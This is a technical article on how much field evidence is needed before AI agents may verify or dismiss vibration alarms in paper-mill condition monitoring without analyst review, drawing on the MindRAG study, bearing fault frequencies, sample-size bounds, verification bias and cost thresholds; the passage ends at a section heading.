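# Field validation of AI alarm verification in industrial condition monitoring: what must be shown before agents act without analyst review

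## Alarms, analysts and what an AI verifier decides

Condition monitoring means measuring vibration, temperature and similar quantities on running machines to find faults before they cause a failure. Vibration is the usual choice for rotating machines because a damaged bearing or gear shakes the machine in a recognisable pattern. Sensors send their measurements to a monitoring system, the software that stores them and raises an alarm when a value breaks a rule or crosses a threshold. An analyst, someone with years of training in reading these signals, then judges whether a fault caused the alarm and recommends maintenance.

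Most of the alarms are uninformative and good analysts are scarce, so researchers have begun to try AI agents on alarm verification, which means deciding whether an existing alarm reflects a fault that needs action. An agent here is a language model that can call tools to fetch plant data and to dismiss an alarm, pass it on or act on it. When an analyst checks each verdict, they may catch a wrong one. When the agent acts without review, its dismissal or work order takes effect before any analyst has looked at it. This case is harder because it is difficult to say what live testing would have to show before a plant allowed it.

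### From sensor to work order

A research group at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden has worked on the analysts' problem since 2020, together with two paper mills and the bearing manufacturer SKF. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that makes kraftliner, the strong brown paper on the outside of cardboard boxes. Wet pulp runs through forming and press sections, then through a long row of drying sections, where it passes over large hot cylinders. Each cylinder turns in a bearing at either end. An accelerometer, a sensor mounted on the bearing housing, converts vibration into a voltage.

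The system normally stores a recording from that sensor four times a day, each with 8,192 measurements taken over 6.4 seconds. A Fourier transform turns the recording into a spectrum, which shows how strongly the bearing vibrates at each frequency up to 500 Hz (cycles per second), in 3,200 narrow steps. Between recordings, the system also logs two values hundreds of times a day: the average vibration level, which gives a rough picture of the machine's condition, and the bias voltage across the sensor, which reflects the sensor's health more than the machine's.

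Nobody could read all of this, so analysts set rules for each monitored component. A typical rule is a threshold on a value computed from the signal, such as three standard deviations above that value's average when the bearing was new. When the value crosses the threshold, the analyst receives an alarm, opens the spectra and trends, and decides whether to look further. An analyst who finds a fault writes an annotation (a short note on the machine's condition) and eventually a work order that sends out a maintenance crew.

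*Technical Language Supervision for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis in Process Industry* (Löwenmark, Taal and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the annotations on one real drying-cylinder bearing. Four months after the first sign of a fault, the analysts noted low levels of damage to the bearing's outer ring, visible in a specially filtered version of the signal. At ten months, the damage also appeared in the ordinary velocity spectrum, as overtones between 1,000 and 2,000 Hz, and the analysts wrote a work order. Two months later, the crew had replaced the bearing and the levels were low again.

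So a year passed between the first sign and the new bearing, and for most of it the right response was to keep watching. An alarm in month four would have reflected real damage but required no work from the crew. Anyone scoring an agent on such cases has to decide beforehand whether "keep watch" counts as action, because an agent that dismisses the early alarm is wrong only if it does. Counting it seems the safer convention, since an analyst needs the early sign to plan the replacement for a scheduled stop.

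### Damaged bearings and broken cables

A rolling bearing consists of two steel rings, the races, with balls or rollers between them. In the usual arrangement the inner race turns with the shaft and the outer race stays still in its housing. Once a pit forms in a race, every roller that runs over it gives a small knock, and the bearing's geometry fixes the rate of the knocks. Matania, Bachar and colleagues (2024), in *Signal Processing for the Condition-Based Maintenance of Rotating Machines via Vibration Analysis*, list the quantities that matter: the number of rollers *n*, the shaft speed *f*, the roller diameter *d*, the diameter *D* of the circle through the rollers' centres, and the contact angle *α*. The two standard formulas are:

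BPFO = (*n*/2) × *f* × (1 − (*d*/*D*) cos *α*)

BPFI = (*n*/2) × *f* × (1 + (*d*/*D*) cos *α*)

BPFO is the ball-pass frequency of the outer race and BPFI that of the inner race. If a bearing has 20 rollers, a diameter ratio of 0.15 and a contact angle of zero, and its shaft turns four times a second, the rollers strike a pit in the outer race 34 times a second and a pit in the inner race 46 times. The inner-race rate is higher because the inner race turns faster than the rollers travel around the bearing, so more of them cross any given spot each second. An analyst who knows the bearing type can work out both frequencies from catalogue data before any damage exists.

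The knocks are weak, though, and do not show up directly at 34 or 46 Hz in an ordinary spectrum. Each one makes the bearing, housing and sensor ring at a much higher frequency. As *Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery Using Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* explains, this ringing rises and falls at the defect frequency. Analysis software therefore filters out the slow movements of the shaft, traces the outline of the remaining signal (the envelope) and takes the envelope's spectrum. The Swedish analysts first saw their damaged bearing in this filtered signal. Even there, a bearing fault does not grow steadily. Levels can rise enough to be annotated and then nearly vanish, so one quiet recording does not show that a bearing is sound.

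A faulty sensor or cable instead adds a constant offset to the signal, and the spectrum is highest near zero frequency and falls away from there. In a note that Löwenmark and colleagues reproduce, one analyst attributed a raised level to the sensor because a live measurement gave "the world's ski slope" (translated from Swedish). But these disturbances come and go seemingly at random, with normal recordings in between. Some occur even though the machine and sensor are both healthy. When an operator knocks a cable, or someone moves a strongly magnetic object close to the sensor, the system stores a corrupted signal.

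A threshold rule tests only whether a number is too high, so it can't tell a bad connection from a bad bearing when both produce high numbers. Bad connections are common on paper machines, which have thousands of sensors, many of them exposed to heat and humidity. According to SKF Evolution's *Condition Monitoring with AI at Your Elbow*, these faults are easy to fix, but an analyst usually needs a lot of time to find them in the data.

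Sensor faults can also hide damage to the machine. One annotation in the Swedish database records outer-race damage in a drive-side bearing. The analyst saw it through the sensor on the opposite side because the drive-side sensor was broken. An agent that dismissed the drive-side alarm as "only a sensor fault" would have been right about the sensor but left the damaged bearing without its nearest sensor.

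### How bad the alarms are

Löwenmark and colleagues interviewed analysts at two large process companies in northern Sweden and at an international supplier of equipment and monitoring systems. Their 2025 paper describes the starting problem as high recall with low precision. Recall is the share of real faults that set off an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that have a real fault behind them. According to the paper, analysts consider less than 20% of alarms informative. The researchers drew up a list of improvements from the interviews, and fewer false alarms, especially from cables and sensors, came first.

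According to the group's 2021 paper, each analyst handled around 5,000 alarms a year, and at most 20% of them pointed to component faults. That comes to a little over twenty alarms per working day, of which perhaps four point to a component fault. SKF Evolution reports that, in the worst case, an analyst spends several hours a day on false alarms and other bad data before starting on the real problems.

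These figures show a problem worth solving, but they are a less reliable baseline for judging an agent, for two reasons. The first is that the 2021 paper separates component faults from "temporary or constant signal malfunctions", so the 80% includes alarms from permanently broken cables. Somebody has to replace those cables, and the same analysts write work orders for them. If a false alarm is one with no fault behind it that needs action, then the first alarm from a broken cable is true and repeat alarms are redundant. The share of strictly false alarms could therefore be well below 80%.

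The second reason concerns recall, for which Löwenmark and colleagues give no number. Recall would be hard to measure because a fault that never sets off an alarm may leave no annotation either, and they warn that a lack of annotations does not mean a lack of faults. The description "high recall" is based on the experience of people who see the alarms and learn about other faults mainly when something breaks.

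### Four outcomes

For each alarm, the machine either has a fault that needs action or it does not, and the agent either passes the alarm on or dismisses it.

| | Agent passes the alarm on | Agent dismisses the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault that needs action** | The analyst or the crew can deal with it in time | The fault goes on growing, and becomes a missed fault unless a later alarm gets through |
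| **No such fault** | The analyst loses some time, or the crew does a needless job | The plant saves the analyst's time |

Retention and precision summarise the table. Retention is the share of real alarms, meaning those with a real fault behind them, that the agent passes on. An agent's precision is the share of the alarms it passes on that are real. Suppose an analyst receives 5,000 alarms a year, of which 1,000 are real, and an agent retains 95% of the real ones and dismisses 80% of the rest. It passes on 950 real alarms and 800 false ones, so precision rises from 20% to 54% and the analyst has almost two thirds fewer alarms to review. The agent also dismisses 50 real alarms. These are only about one in 65 of its 3,250 dismissals, so someone who checked a few dozen dismissals could easily conclude that the agent makes no mistakes.

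Fifty wrong dismissals may result in fewer than fifty missed faults, because a bearing that takes a year to fail will probably set off more than one alarm, and each gives the agent another chance to catch the fault. How much the later alarms help depends on why the agent was wrong. If it mistook outer-race damage for a loose cable in May, and the June recordings look much the same, it will quite likely make the same mistake again.

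A verifier cannot catch a fault that raised no alarm. With one alarm per fault, the share of faults that reach a person is the monitoring system's recall multiplied by the agent's retention. If both are 95%, about 90% of faults reach a person. Adding a verifier cannot raise that share and may lower it, so any gain has to come from elsewhere, mainly from what analysts do with the time they save. An agent that searches the raw data and raises its own alarms could find more faults, but that is a different task and needs a separate test.

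The two kinds of error also do different harm. After a wrong dismissal, the fault continues to develop, and in a paper mill the failure of one component can stop the whole production line. A needless work order wastes a crew's time and perhaps a good bearing, and opening a healthy machine can introduce a fault. Human analysts also order needless work. The 2021 paper gives the example of an analyst who mistakes a minor fault for a severe one and orders a replacement.

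Löwenmark and colleagues weighed harms in a similar way when they wrote their agent's instructions. They warned the agent that a slow response to looseness in a machine can lead to a critical breakdown, and that a false alarm makes the analyst do a pointless check and trust the agent less. They also told it that suspected cable or sensor faults are less harmful and can wait until at least ten batches of data confirm them.

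The two errors also differ in how easy they are to detect, which matters a great deal for testing. The crew discovers a needless work order when it opens the machine and finds nothing wrong. But a wrong dismissal looks like a correct one until a later alarm or a breakdown exposes it, and without analyst review, nobody has a reason to check.

### Why this is not a safety shutdown system

Plants also run machinery protection systems, which use some of the same kinds of sensor as condition monitoring systems. An article by the bearing manufacturer Schaeffler in Pumps & Systems compares the two. A condition monitoring system tests a machine periodically, from once an hour to once a month, and can give weeks or months of warning. A protection system receives data continuously through hardwired sensors, alerts its users within seconds and in some cases shuts the machine down automatically. It is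 meant for equipment such as large turbines, where a failure could injure or kill people.

Protection systems are simple by design. The sensor manufacturer Meggitt, in *Bridging the gap between machinery protection and condition monitoring*, notes that they typically use a few reliable values, such as the overall vibration level, to trigger a shutdown. When in doubt, they can shut the machine down, because safety engineering treats a stopped machine as safe. A false shutdown is therefore rarely a safety concern and mostly an economic one, according to Meggitt, whereas a missed shutdown can be dangerous.

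Alarm verification has no such default. Passing on every doubtful alarm brings back the overload the agent was supposed to relieve, and dismissing doubtful alarms lets faults grow. Slow faults give weeks of warning, which leaves time for a second alarm or a second opinion. According to Schaeffler's article, sudden, catastrophic failures do happen but are not the norm. The protection system should keep working whatever the agent decides about an alarm.

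### Where analyst review falls away

In a 2025 paper, Löwenmark and colleagues describe four levels at which agents could assist in a plant. The most mature is knowledge retrieval, along with the management of alarms and reports. For example, an analyst asks which bearing faults in a drying section still lack a work order, and the agent searches old annotations without analysing any vibration signals. The next level is diagnosis on request, where the agent looks for past cases that resemble a given signal and offers an assessment. At both levels, the analyst asks the question and decides what to do with the answer.

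At the level of alarm generation and verification, the agent runs alongside the analysts and examines data without waiting for a question. As Löwenmark and colleagues describe it, the agent might rank alarms by how critical they are, which hides nothing, or it might discard redundant alarms about faults that somebody has already found, such as cable and sensor faults. Analysts do not get to confirm a discarded alarm, although the heading for this level includes the words "for analyst confirmation". Unreviewed action therefore begins here, one level earlier than the headings suggest, and it begins with dismissals, whose errors are the hardest to see.

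The most autonomous level is automatic maintenance reports for well-identified, repetitive faults, such as cable and sensor faults. These are a sensible first candidate because they are common, cheap to repair and less harmful than a failing bearing. However, their symptoms appear and vanish without warning, and they were the main cause of false alarms when the group tested its agent, MindRAG, on past plant data. Löwenmark described a less autonomous arrangement for the same faults to SKF Evolution, in which the AI identifies the fault and the analyst reviews and confirms the diagnosis.

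Löwenmark and colleagues attach conditions to both autonomous levels. For alarm verification, they call for further testing of how robust the agents are in the field. They would accept automatic reports only after field testing in which analysts can verify the proposed reports directly. They also say a gap must first be closed in their experiments, which used only recordings from around the time of an annotation. An agent in service would mostly process recordings that no analyst has commented on, and checking its verdicts on those would take a lot of expert work. They do not say how many alarms such a field test should cover, or what rate of wrong dismissals would count as failure.

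## How much evidence a claim about false alarms and missed faults needs

A plant can work out both figures, at least roughly, from its alarm counts and costs. The calculations below use an imaginary plant with illustrative figures. The methods are standard in medicine, engineering and legal document search.

### From a thousand alarms to ten missed faults

Take the agent from the earlier example, which retains 95% of the real alarms and dismisses 80% of the false ones. It sorts 1,000 alarms, 200 of them real, like this:

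| | Passed on | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real alarms** | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| **False alarms** | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| **Total** | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

As before, precision rises from 20% to 54%, and ten real faults now sit in the dismissed pile. If *π* is the share of alarms that are real, *r* the retention and *s* the share of false alarms that the agent dismisses, then:

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *s*))

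Precision depends heavily on *π*, so it doesn't carry over from one plant to another. Where 5% of alarms are real, the same agent's precision is 20%. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. Where 20% of alarms are real, this agent judges 83% of all alarms correctly, but an agent that dismissed every alarm would score 80%.

The plant ultimately cares about faults, including those that never set off an alarm. The sensitivity of the whole chain is the monitoring system's recall multiplied by the agent's retention, or more exactly:

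P(fault reaches analyst) = P(alarm, given a fault) × P(passed on, given a fault and an alarm)

The equation holds even if the two steps fail on the same difficult faults, provided that the retention figure comes from faults that raised alarms. Suppose the monitoring system detects 90% of faults and each detected fault raises one alarm. If there are 200 real alarms, there are about 222 faults, of which about 22 raise no alarm. The agent wrongly dismisses the alarms for another ten, so the chain's sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. A test of the agent alone can only show how many missed faults the agent adds.

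With two alarms per fault, the agent would miss 0.25% of faults if its errors were independent, but 5% if it always repeated its mistake on the second alarm.

### How many real alarms without a miss

Suppose a plant wants to show that the agent loses fewer than 1% of real alarms. If the agent's true loss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, it gets through *n* real alarms without a miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The test should be long enough that an agent with a 1% loss rate would rarely get through it by luck. If "rarely" means one time in twenty, the plant needs the smallest *n* for which:

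0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

If an agent misses none of 299 real alarms, we can claim with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is under 1%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the formula behind this figure for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. Likewise, after 20 real alarms without a miss, an agent's true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

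If the agent misses one alarm, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one miss:

0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest *n* is now 473. These numbers also appear in nuclear engineering. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) examines a way of setting safety limits from computer simulations. Engineers run a simulation many times with varied inputs and take the largest result as a limit that should lie above 99% of all possible results. The limit is too low only if every run lands in the lower 99%, which has probability 0.99ⁿ, so they need 299 runs. They need 473 runs if they use the second-largest result and 628 if they use the third-largest. According to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, the method is popular in the nuclear industry because it is simple and fits established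 regulatory frameworks.

The longer tests are worth considering because the shortest one often rejects good agents:

| Misses allowed | Real alarms needed | Chance that an agent with a true loss rate of 0.5% passes | Chance that an agent with a true loss rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

An agent that loses 0.5% of real alarms comfortably meets the requirement but would still fail the 299-alarm test almost four times out of five. To pass reliably, an agent must have a loss rate of about a tenth of the limit. The plant must choose the row before the trial starts. If it plans for 299 alarms, sees one miss and then extends the trial to 473, an agent with a 1% loss rate passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

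How long this takes depends on how common the faults are. At 2,000 alarms a year, 20% of them real, the plant has 400 real alarms a year and reaches 299 in nine months. Someone has to examine about 1,500 alarms in that time to find out which are real. If a serious class of fault, such as inner-race damage on the large cylinders, accounts for 2% of all alarms, the plant would have 40 of these a year and need seven and a half years without a miss, or almost twelve years with one. An overall retention figure can't replace that evidence, because an agent could lose one in ten of these serious alarms and still lose only 1% of all real alarms.

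Ten similar plants could pool their data and finish in nine months, if their machines and faults are alike enough. A single plant would probably replace the language model several times in seven years, and the old results would be weak evidence about the new model unless someone showed that the two behave alike.

Papers on language models often use a different formula for error bars, the standard error √(*θ*(1 − *θ*)/*N*), where *θ* is the observed success rate and *N* the number of cases. After 299 successes in 299 cases, *θ* is 1 and the error bar has zero width, as if the agent could never make a mistake. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes this problem and a less obvious one. In its simulations with 100 cases, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian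 one, and finds the exact Clopper-Pearson interval too wide in practice. The 299-alarm calculation is a one-sided version of that exact interval, but the choice makes little difference here, because a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all loss rates as equally likely requires 298 alarms.

### Repeated alarms from one machine

All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent, and a plant's alarms generally are not. One worn bearing may set off five alarms in two months, with much the same spectrum each time. An agent that judges the first alarm correctly will probably judge the other four correctly too, so they add little evidence.

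Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in language models, uses the usual formula, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of alarms per machine and *ρ* is the correlation between the agent's results on two alarms from the same machine. Dividing the number of alarms by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent alarms. Suppose a plant collects 300 real alarms from 60 machines, five from each, and *ρ* is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the 300 alarms are worth about 100 independent ones. With no misses, the plant can claim a loss rate under 3%, not under 1%. To claim a rate under 1%, it would need about 900 such alarms from 180 machines. If *ρ* is 1, the 300 alarms are worth 60 and the bound rises to almost 5%. *Intra-cluster correlation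 coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* likewise explains that if all the patients at a clinic were identical, measuring a second one would add nothing.

Allowing for related questions can greatly increase the standard error in real tests of language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analysed a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was about three times the naive one when questions were grouped by passage, so the test carried roughly as much information as a thousand independent questions. Miller also warns against counting several answers to one question as separate cases, so running an agent five times over 60 stored alarms doesn't produce 300 cases.

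A plant that sees no misses can't estimate *ρ*, because when every result is a success, the data contain no information about whether failures would come in groups. Miller's grouped standard error is zero in that case, as is the simple one. The plant has to assume a value for *ρ* or try several. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson's disease care* describes a useful way to try several. The researchers had 1,813 treatment episodes and couldn't tell which belonged to the same patient, so they recalculated their results for average group sizes from 1 to 3 and correlations from 0 to 0.5. They recorded how strong the correlation had to be before each result stopped being statistically significant.

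Counting each fault once is simpler and probably better for alarms. The agent succeeds on a fault if it passes on at least one alarm early enough for a planned repair. But if the plant's 400 real alarms a year come from 80 separate faults, a test with 299 faults takes almost four years, compared with nine months for 299 alarms. Even separate faults aren't fully independent, because a damp month can corrode a whole row of connectors, and an agent that misreads the alarms from one may misread the alarms from all of them.

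### What happens when people check only the alarms passed on

Once an agent acts without review, analysts see only the alarms it passes on. In the example, they find 190 real faults among 350 alarms. The agent passed on every known fault, so its retention appears to be 100%, but this calculation omits the ten faults among the alarms it dismissed.

Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when doctors order the definitive examination mainly for patients who test positive. It is also easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

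*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates verification bias with an imaginary cancer-screening programme for 500 people. The scan looks abnormal in 100 people, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among the people who have biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans have a biopsy, so the five cancers found imply about 50 in that whole group. Three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans have a biopsy, so the 50 cancers found imply about 67. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%.

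The same correction works for alarms. Let *R*₁ be the number of real faults that people find among the passed alarms they check, and *q*₁ the share of passed alarms they check. *R*₂ and *q*₂ are the same quantities for dismissed alarms. Then:

estimated retention = (*R*₁/*q*₁) / (*R*₁/*q*₁ + *R*₂/*q*₂)

The plant therefore needs an audit sample, a random share of dismissed alarms that people check all the same. Suppose it checks all 350 passed alarms and 10% of the 650 dismissed ones, which is 65. If the auditors find one real fault, it stands for ten, and estimated retention is 190/(190 + 10) = 95%. That happens to be correct, but the plant could easily have drawn a different sample:

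| Real faults found in the audit sample | Chance of this result | Estimated retention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 100% |
| 1 | 39% | 95% |
| 2 | 19% | 90% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 86% or less |

So in about a third of such audits, the plant would conclude that the agent had lost nothing. An audit that does find one fault is still weak evidence, because the exact 95% interval runs from 1 to 51 real faults among the 650 dismissals, which puts retention between 79% and 99.5%. If the auditors find no fault, the plant still can't rule out 27 lost faults at 95% confidence, which would mean a retention of 88%.

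Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in a screening example, where the corrected sensitivity is 87% if one cancer is found in the 40 biopsies of people with normal scans, and 77% if two are. They also simulated a study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive examination. The standard correction produced 95% intervals for the test's overall accuracy that contained the true value only 77% of the time. They conclude that the correction is inadequate when there are few false negatives. This is a problem for plants, which would only consider letting an agent dismiss alarms without review if they expected few false negatives.

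The plant can narrow the interval by checking more dismissals. If it audits half of the 650 and finds five faults, the interval is about 91% to 97%, but the analysts do 325 extra reviews and the agent saves half as much work. Keeping the audit at 10% and waiting for 10,000 alarms gives about the same interval, but takes five years at 2,000 alarms a year.

Lawyers who search large collections of documents have the same difficulty. They use "elusion" to mean the share of unread documents that are relevant. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points, which led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399" in the field. That margin may be good enough for a lawsuit, but two percent of 650 dismissed alarms is 13 faults, more than the agent lost in the example. The actual margin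 is narrower when elusion is close to zero. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares ways of calculating an interval for recall when people sample the retrieved and discarded documents separately. A plant would need the same kind of interval if it checked only a sample of the passed alarms as well as a sample of the dismissed ones.

The correction also requires that the dismissals people check are chosen at random. If analysts pick the ones that look suspicious, they find more faults than a random sample would contain, and multiplying by ten overstates how many faults the agent missed. If they skip machines that are hard to reach, the estimate may be too low.

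### What the auditors and the repair crew can know

The calculations so far assume that whoever checks an alarm learns the truth. The best ground truth (knowledge of the machine's real state) comes from taking the machine apart. A plant won't open 65 healthy-looking machines for an audit, so in practice an analyst looks at the same signals as the agent and gives an opinion.

Errors in that opinion matter most when real faults are rare. Suppose an analyst recognises 90% of the real faults in the dismissed pile but also sees a fault in 2% of the harmless cases. Among the 65 audited dismissals, they will on average report 0.9 real faults and 1.3 that don't exist. More than half of the agent's apparent mistakes are then the analyst's. If the plant knows both error rates, it can correct for them:

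true share of faults = (reported share − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02)

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops this approach for cases where one language model judges another's answers. The method estimates the judge's two error rates on a small set of answers that people have labelled carefully, then tightens the pass mark to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. In a plant, the analyst would be the imperfect judge, and opened machines would supply the small, reliable set. That set has to include some machines the analyst thought were healthy, or it will contain no information about the faults the analyst overlooks.

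When an analyst finds a damaged bearing and the crew replaces it, nobody learns whether it would have failed next week, next year or not before the next planned overhaul. The crew can confirm that the race is pitted, but not that the fault needed action when the alarm went off, which is what makes an alarm real in the sense used here. Whether it needed action remains partly the judgement of the person who ordered the repair.

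This is especially awkward in shadow running, in which the agent judges live alarms and the plant records its verdicts but doesn't act on them. If the agent wrongly dismisses an alarm, the analyst still sees it and orders the repair. The repair protects the machine, but then nobody can tell whether the agent would have caught the fault from a later alarm, or how much damage the delay would have done. Such a trial may end without a breakdown even if the agent is bad, so the absence of breakdowns is no evidence in the agent's favour.

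The crew can partly remedy this by keeping the parts they remove and grading the damage, which at least separates a deep pit from a scratch. When the analyst decides to keep watching, the machine keeps running and later recordings show how the fault developed. But a quiet month after a dismissed alarm proves little if that kind of fault takes a year to develop. The plant has to follow dismissed alarms for about as long as the slowest fault it wants to count takes to develop.

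### False alarms per machine-year

The share of false alarms that an agent dismisses does not show how many false alarms analysts still receive. Suppose the plant's 2,000 alarms a year come from 500 machines. The agent passes on 20% of the 1,600 false ones, so analysts receive 320 false alarms a year, or 0.64 per machine-year (one machine monitored for one year).

The plant then makes its alarm thresholds more sensitive, perhaps because staff trust the agent to handle the extra alarms. The system now raises 4,000 alarms a year, 3,600 of them false. The agent dismisses 85% of the false alarms instead of 80%, because most of the new ones are easy. But the analysts now receive 540 false alarms a year, or 1.08 per machine-year, so they have lost time.

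Counting false alarms per machine-year matters even more when an agent searches the data and raises its own alarms. The share of healthy machines with a false alarm will be low if each machine runs for only a few days in the test. Löwenmark and colleagues' agent raised one false alarm in 20 short tests on mostly healthy data, and they note that the rate would rise in longer tests.

A limit similar to the one for real alarms applies to needless work orders when a trial produces none. If the trial covers 100 machine-years, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3 divided by 100, or 0.03 per machine-year. At that rate, 500 machines would produce 15 needless work orders a year.

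### When dismissal without review is worth the risk

The loss rate a plant should accept depends on what the errors cost, so none of the above determines it. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule of estimating the probability of each possible state and choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. The best action may be one that suits an unlikely state. In Elkan's example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

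For an alarm, let *p* be the probability of a real fault, *c* the cost of an analyst's review and *L* the loss if the agent wrongly dismisses the alarm. A review costs *c* whether or not the fault is real. An unreviewed dismissal costs nothing if the alarm is false and *L* if it is real, so its expected cost is *pL*. Dismissing without review is cheaper only if:

*pL* < *c*, or equivalently *p* < *c*/*L*

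*L* should be the extra cost of a late repair or a breakdown compared with a planned repair, since the plant pays for a planned repair even when the analyst finds the fault. Elkan shows how easily people make the mistake of measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known cost table for bank loans assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

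Suppose a review costs 50 euros in analyst time and an unplanned stop costs 50,000 euros more than a planned repair. *L* is then 1,000 times *c*, so the agent may dismiss an alarm without review only if the probability of a real fault is below 0.1%. In the example, 10 of the 650 dismissed alarms were real, or 1.5%, which is about 15 times the limit. The agent saved 32,500 euros by avoiding 650 reviews, but the plant lost 500,000 euros if all 10 faults led to stops. To break even with the same number of dismissals, the agent would have to miss fewer than 0.65 real faults on average, which means retaining 99.7% of them. Alternatively, the plant could use the agent with 95% retention only for faults where a wrong dismissal costs less than 65 reviews. A loose cable on an unimportant roller could well be such a fault, provided the agent can identify it.

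The rule assumes that the analyst recognises every real fault and that a review costs only the analyst's wages. Both assumptions make it stricter than it might be. If the analyst recognises only 80% of real faults, a review prevents less harm and the threshold rises to 0.125%. When the analyst is overloaded, a review also costs more than wages, because an hour spent on a false alarm delays work on a real fault. Neither correction is likely to close a 15-fold gap.

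The rule applies to each alarm separately, so the agent needs a trustworthy probability for each one. Elkan notes that some common classifiers rank cases well but give probabilities much too close to 0 or 1, and recommends finding the right cut-off from data. Language models may well need the same treatment. The probabilities also depend on how common faults were in the calibration data. If the agent is well calibrated on a collection in which half the alarms are real, an alarm it rates at 0.4% should be rated at about 0.1% in a plant where 20% are real. The agent then overestimates the chance of a fault, which is the safer error. An agent calibrated on easy, mostly harmless alarms and then moved to a failing machine would underestimate it.

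To show that fewer than 0.1% of dismissals are wrong, the plant needs far more data than for the 1% claim about retention. According to the documentation of `reliability`, a Python library for engineers, demonstrating 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence requires testing 2,995 items without a failure. The example plant dismisses about 1,300 alarms a year. If people check every dismissal, the test takes two years and four months, and the agent saves no work during that time. With a 10% audit sample, the test takes 23 years.

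Work orders are much easier to test. If a needless job costs *W*, ordering it without review has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, which is below the review cost *c* when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*/*W*. If the job costs as much as 20 reviews, the probability that the fault is real has to be at least 95%. Hallee and Metzroth's table gives a sample size of 59 for 95% at 95% confidence, so the plant could support that claim if the crew found a fault that needed the repair on 59 independent work orders in a row.

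## Replaying past plant data: the MindRAG study

Live cases accumulate slowly, but a plant with a monitoring system has years of recordings and analysts' notes. In a replay, researchers feed the recordings to an agent in their original order and compare its verdicts with what the analysts wrote at the time. This is inexpensive and puts no machine at risk. Löwenmark and colleagues posted such a study of their agent, MindRAG, in June 2025 and called its results preliminary. They knew of no related work on process industry field data of comparable complexity.

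### From a recording to five old notes

The "RAG" in MindRAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and a language model uses them to write its answer. MindRAG looks up old vibration recordings, and the language model reads analysts' notes about the machines those recordings came from.

The data came from a 150-gigabyte backup of SKF Observer, the monitoring system on the kraftliner machine. Löwenmark and colleagues linked recordings to annotations on the same component and stored the number of days between the two. To make recordings from different machines comparable, MindRAG rescales every spectrum so that each position stands for a number of vibrations per shaft turn (an "order") instead of a frequency in hertz. For example, the outer-race pit described earlier causes 34 knocks a second when the shaft turns four times a second and 42.5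 when it turns five times, but 8.5 knocks per turn at both speeds.

It then compares two rescaled spectra, **A** and **B**, by cosine similarity:

cos *θ* = (**A** · **B**) / (‖**A**‖ ‖**B**‖)

The numerator multiplies the spectra position by position and adds up the products, so peaks in the same places raise the score. The denominator cancels out the overall level, so two spectra with the same shape score 1 even if one is ten times as strong. The score is therefore a poor guide to fault severity, which the agent has to get from the notes.

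For each new recording, MindRAG retrieves the five most similar ones from other components. The researchers excluded the component under test because its own notes would have revealed the answer. In these experiments the language model received the retrieved notes, the names of the components they concern and the time between each recording and its note, but not the vibration signal. The timing matters because a recording from ten days before "roller replaced OK" probably contains signs of a fault, while one from ten days after probably doesn't.

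Two searches in the paper show how easily matching can go wrong. An analyst had found outer-race damage on a roller, clearly visible but at low levels, and decided to keep watch. A recording from 17 days later shows the damage well. Its best match was a recording from a drying cylinder, made eleven days before an analyst ordered a new bearing there. The same sensor's recording from one day earlier shows the damage less clearly, and its best match was made eleven days before a note that a sensor needed replacing. The researchers saw no sensor fault in the matched recording and think the two recordings had similar background noise. MindRAG can therefore match a damaged bearing to a note about a sensor when the damage shows less clearly.

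The agent can review more than one recording before deciding. It starts up to 50 days before an annotation and receives data from all the component's measurement channels, one day at a time. After each batch, it either requests more data or stops and reports a fault, which counts as an alarm. If it reaches the end of the data without stopping, the script forces it to give a diagnosis. A second language model, the evaluation agent, then compares the diagnosis with the analyst's note.

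### One bearing and nine other cases

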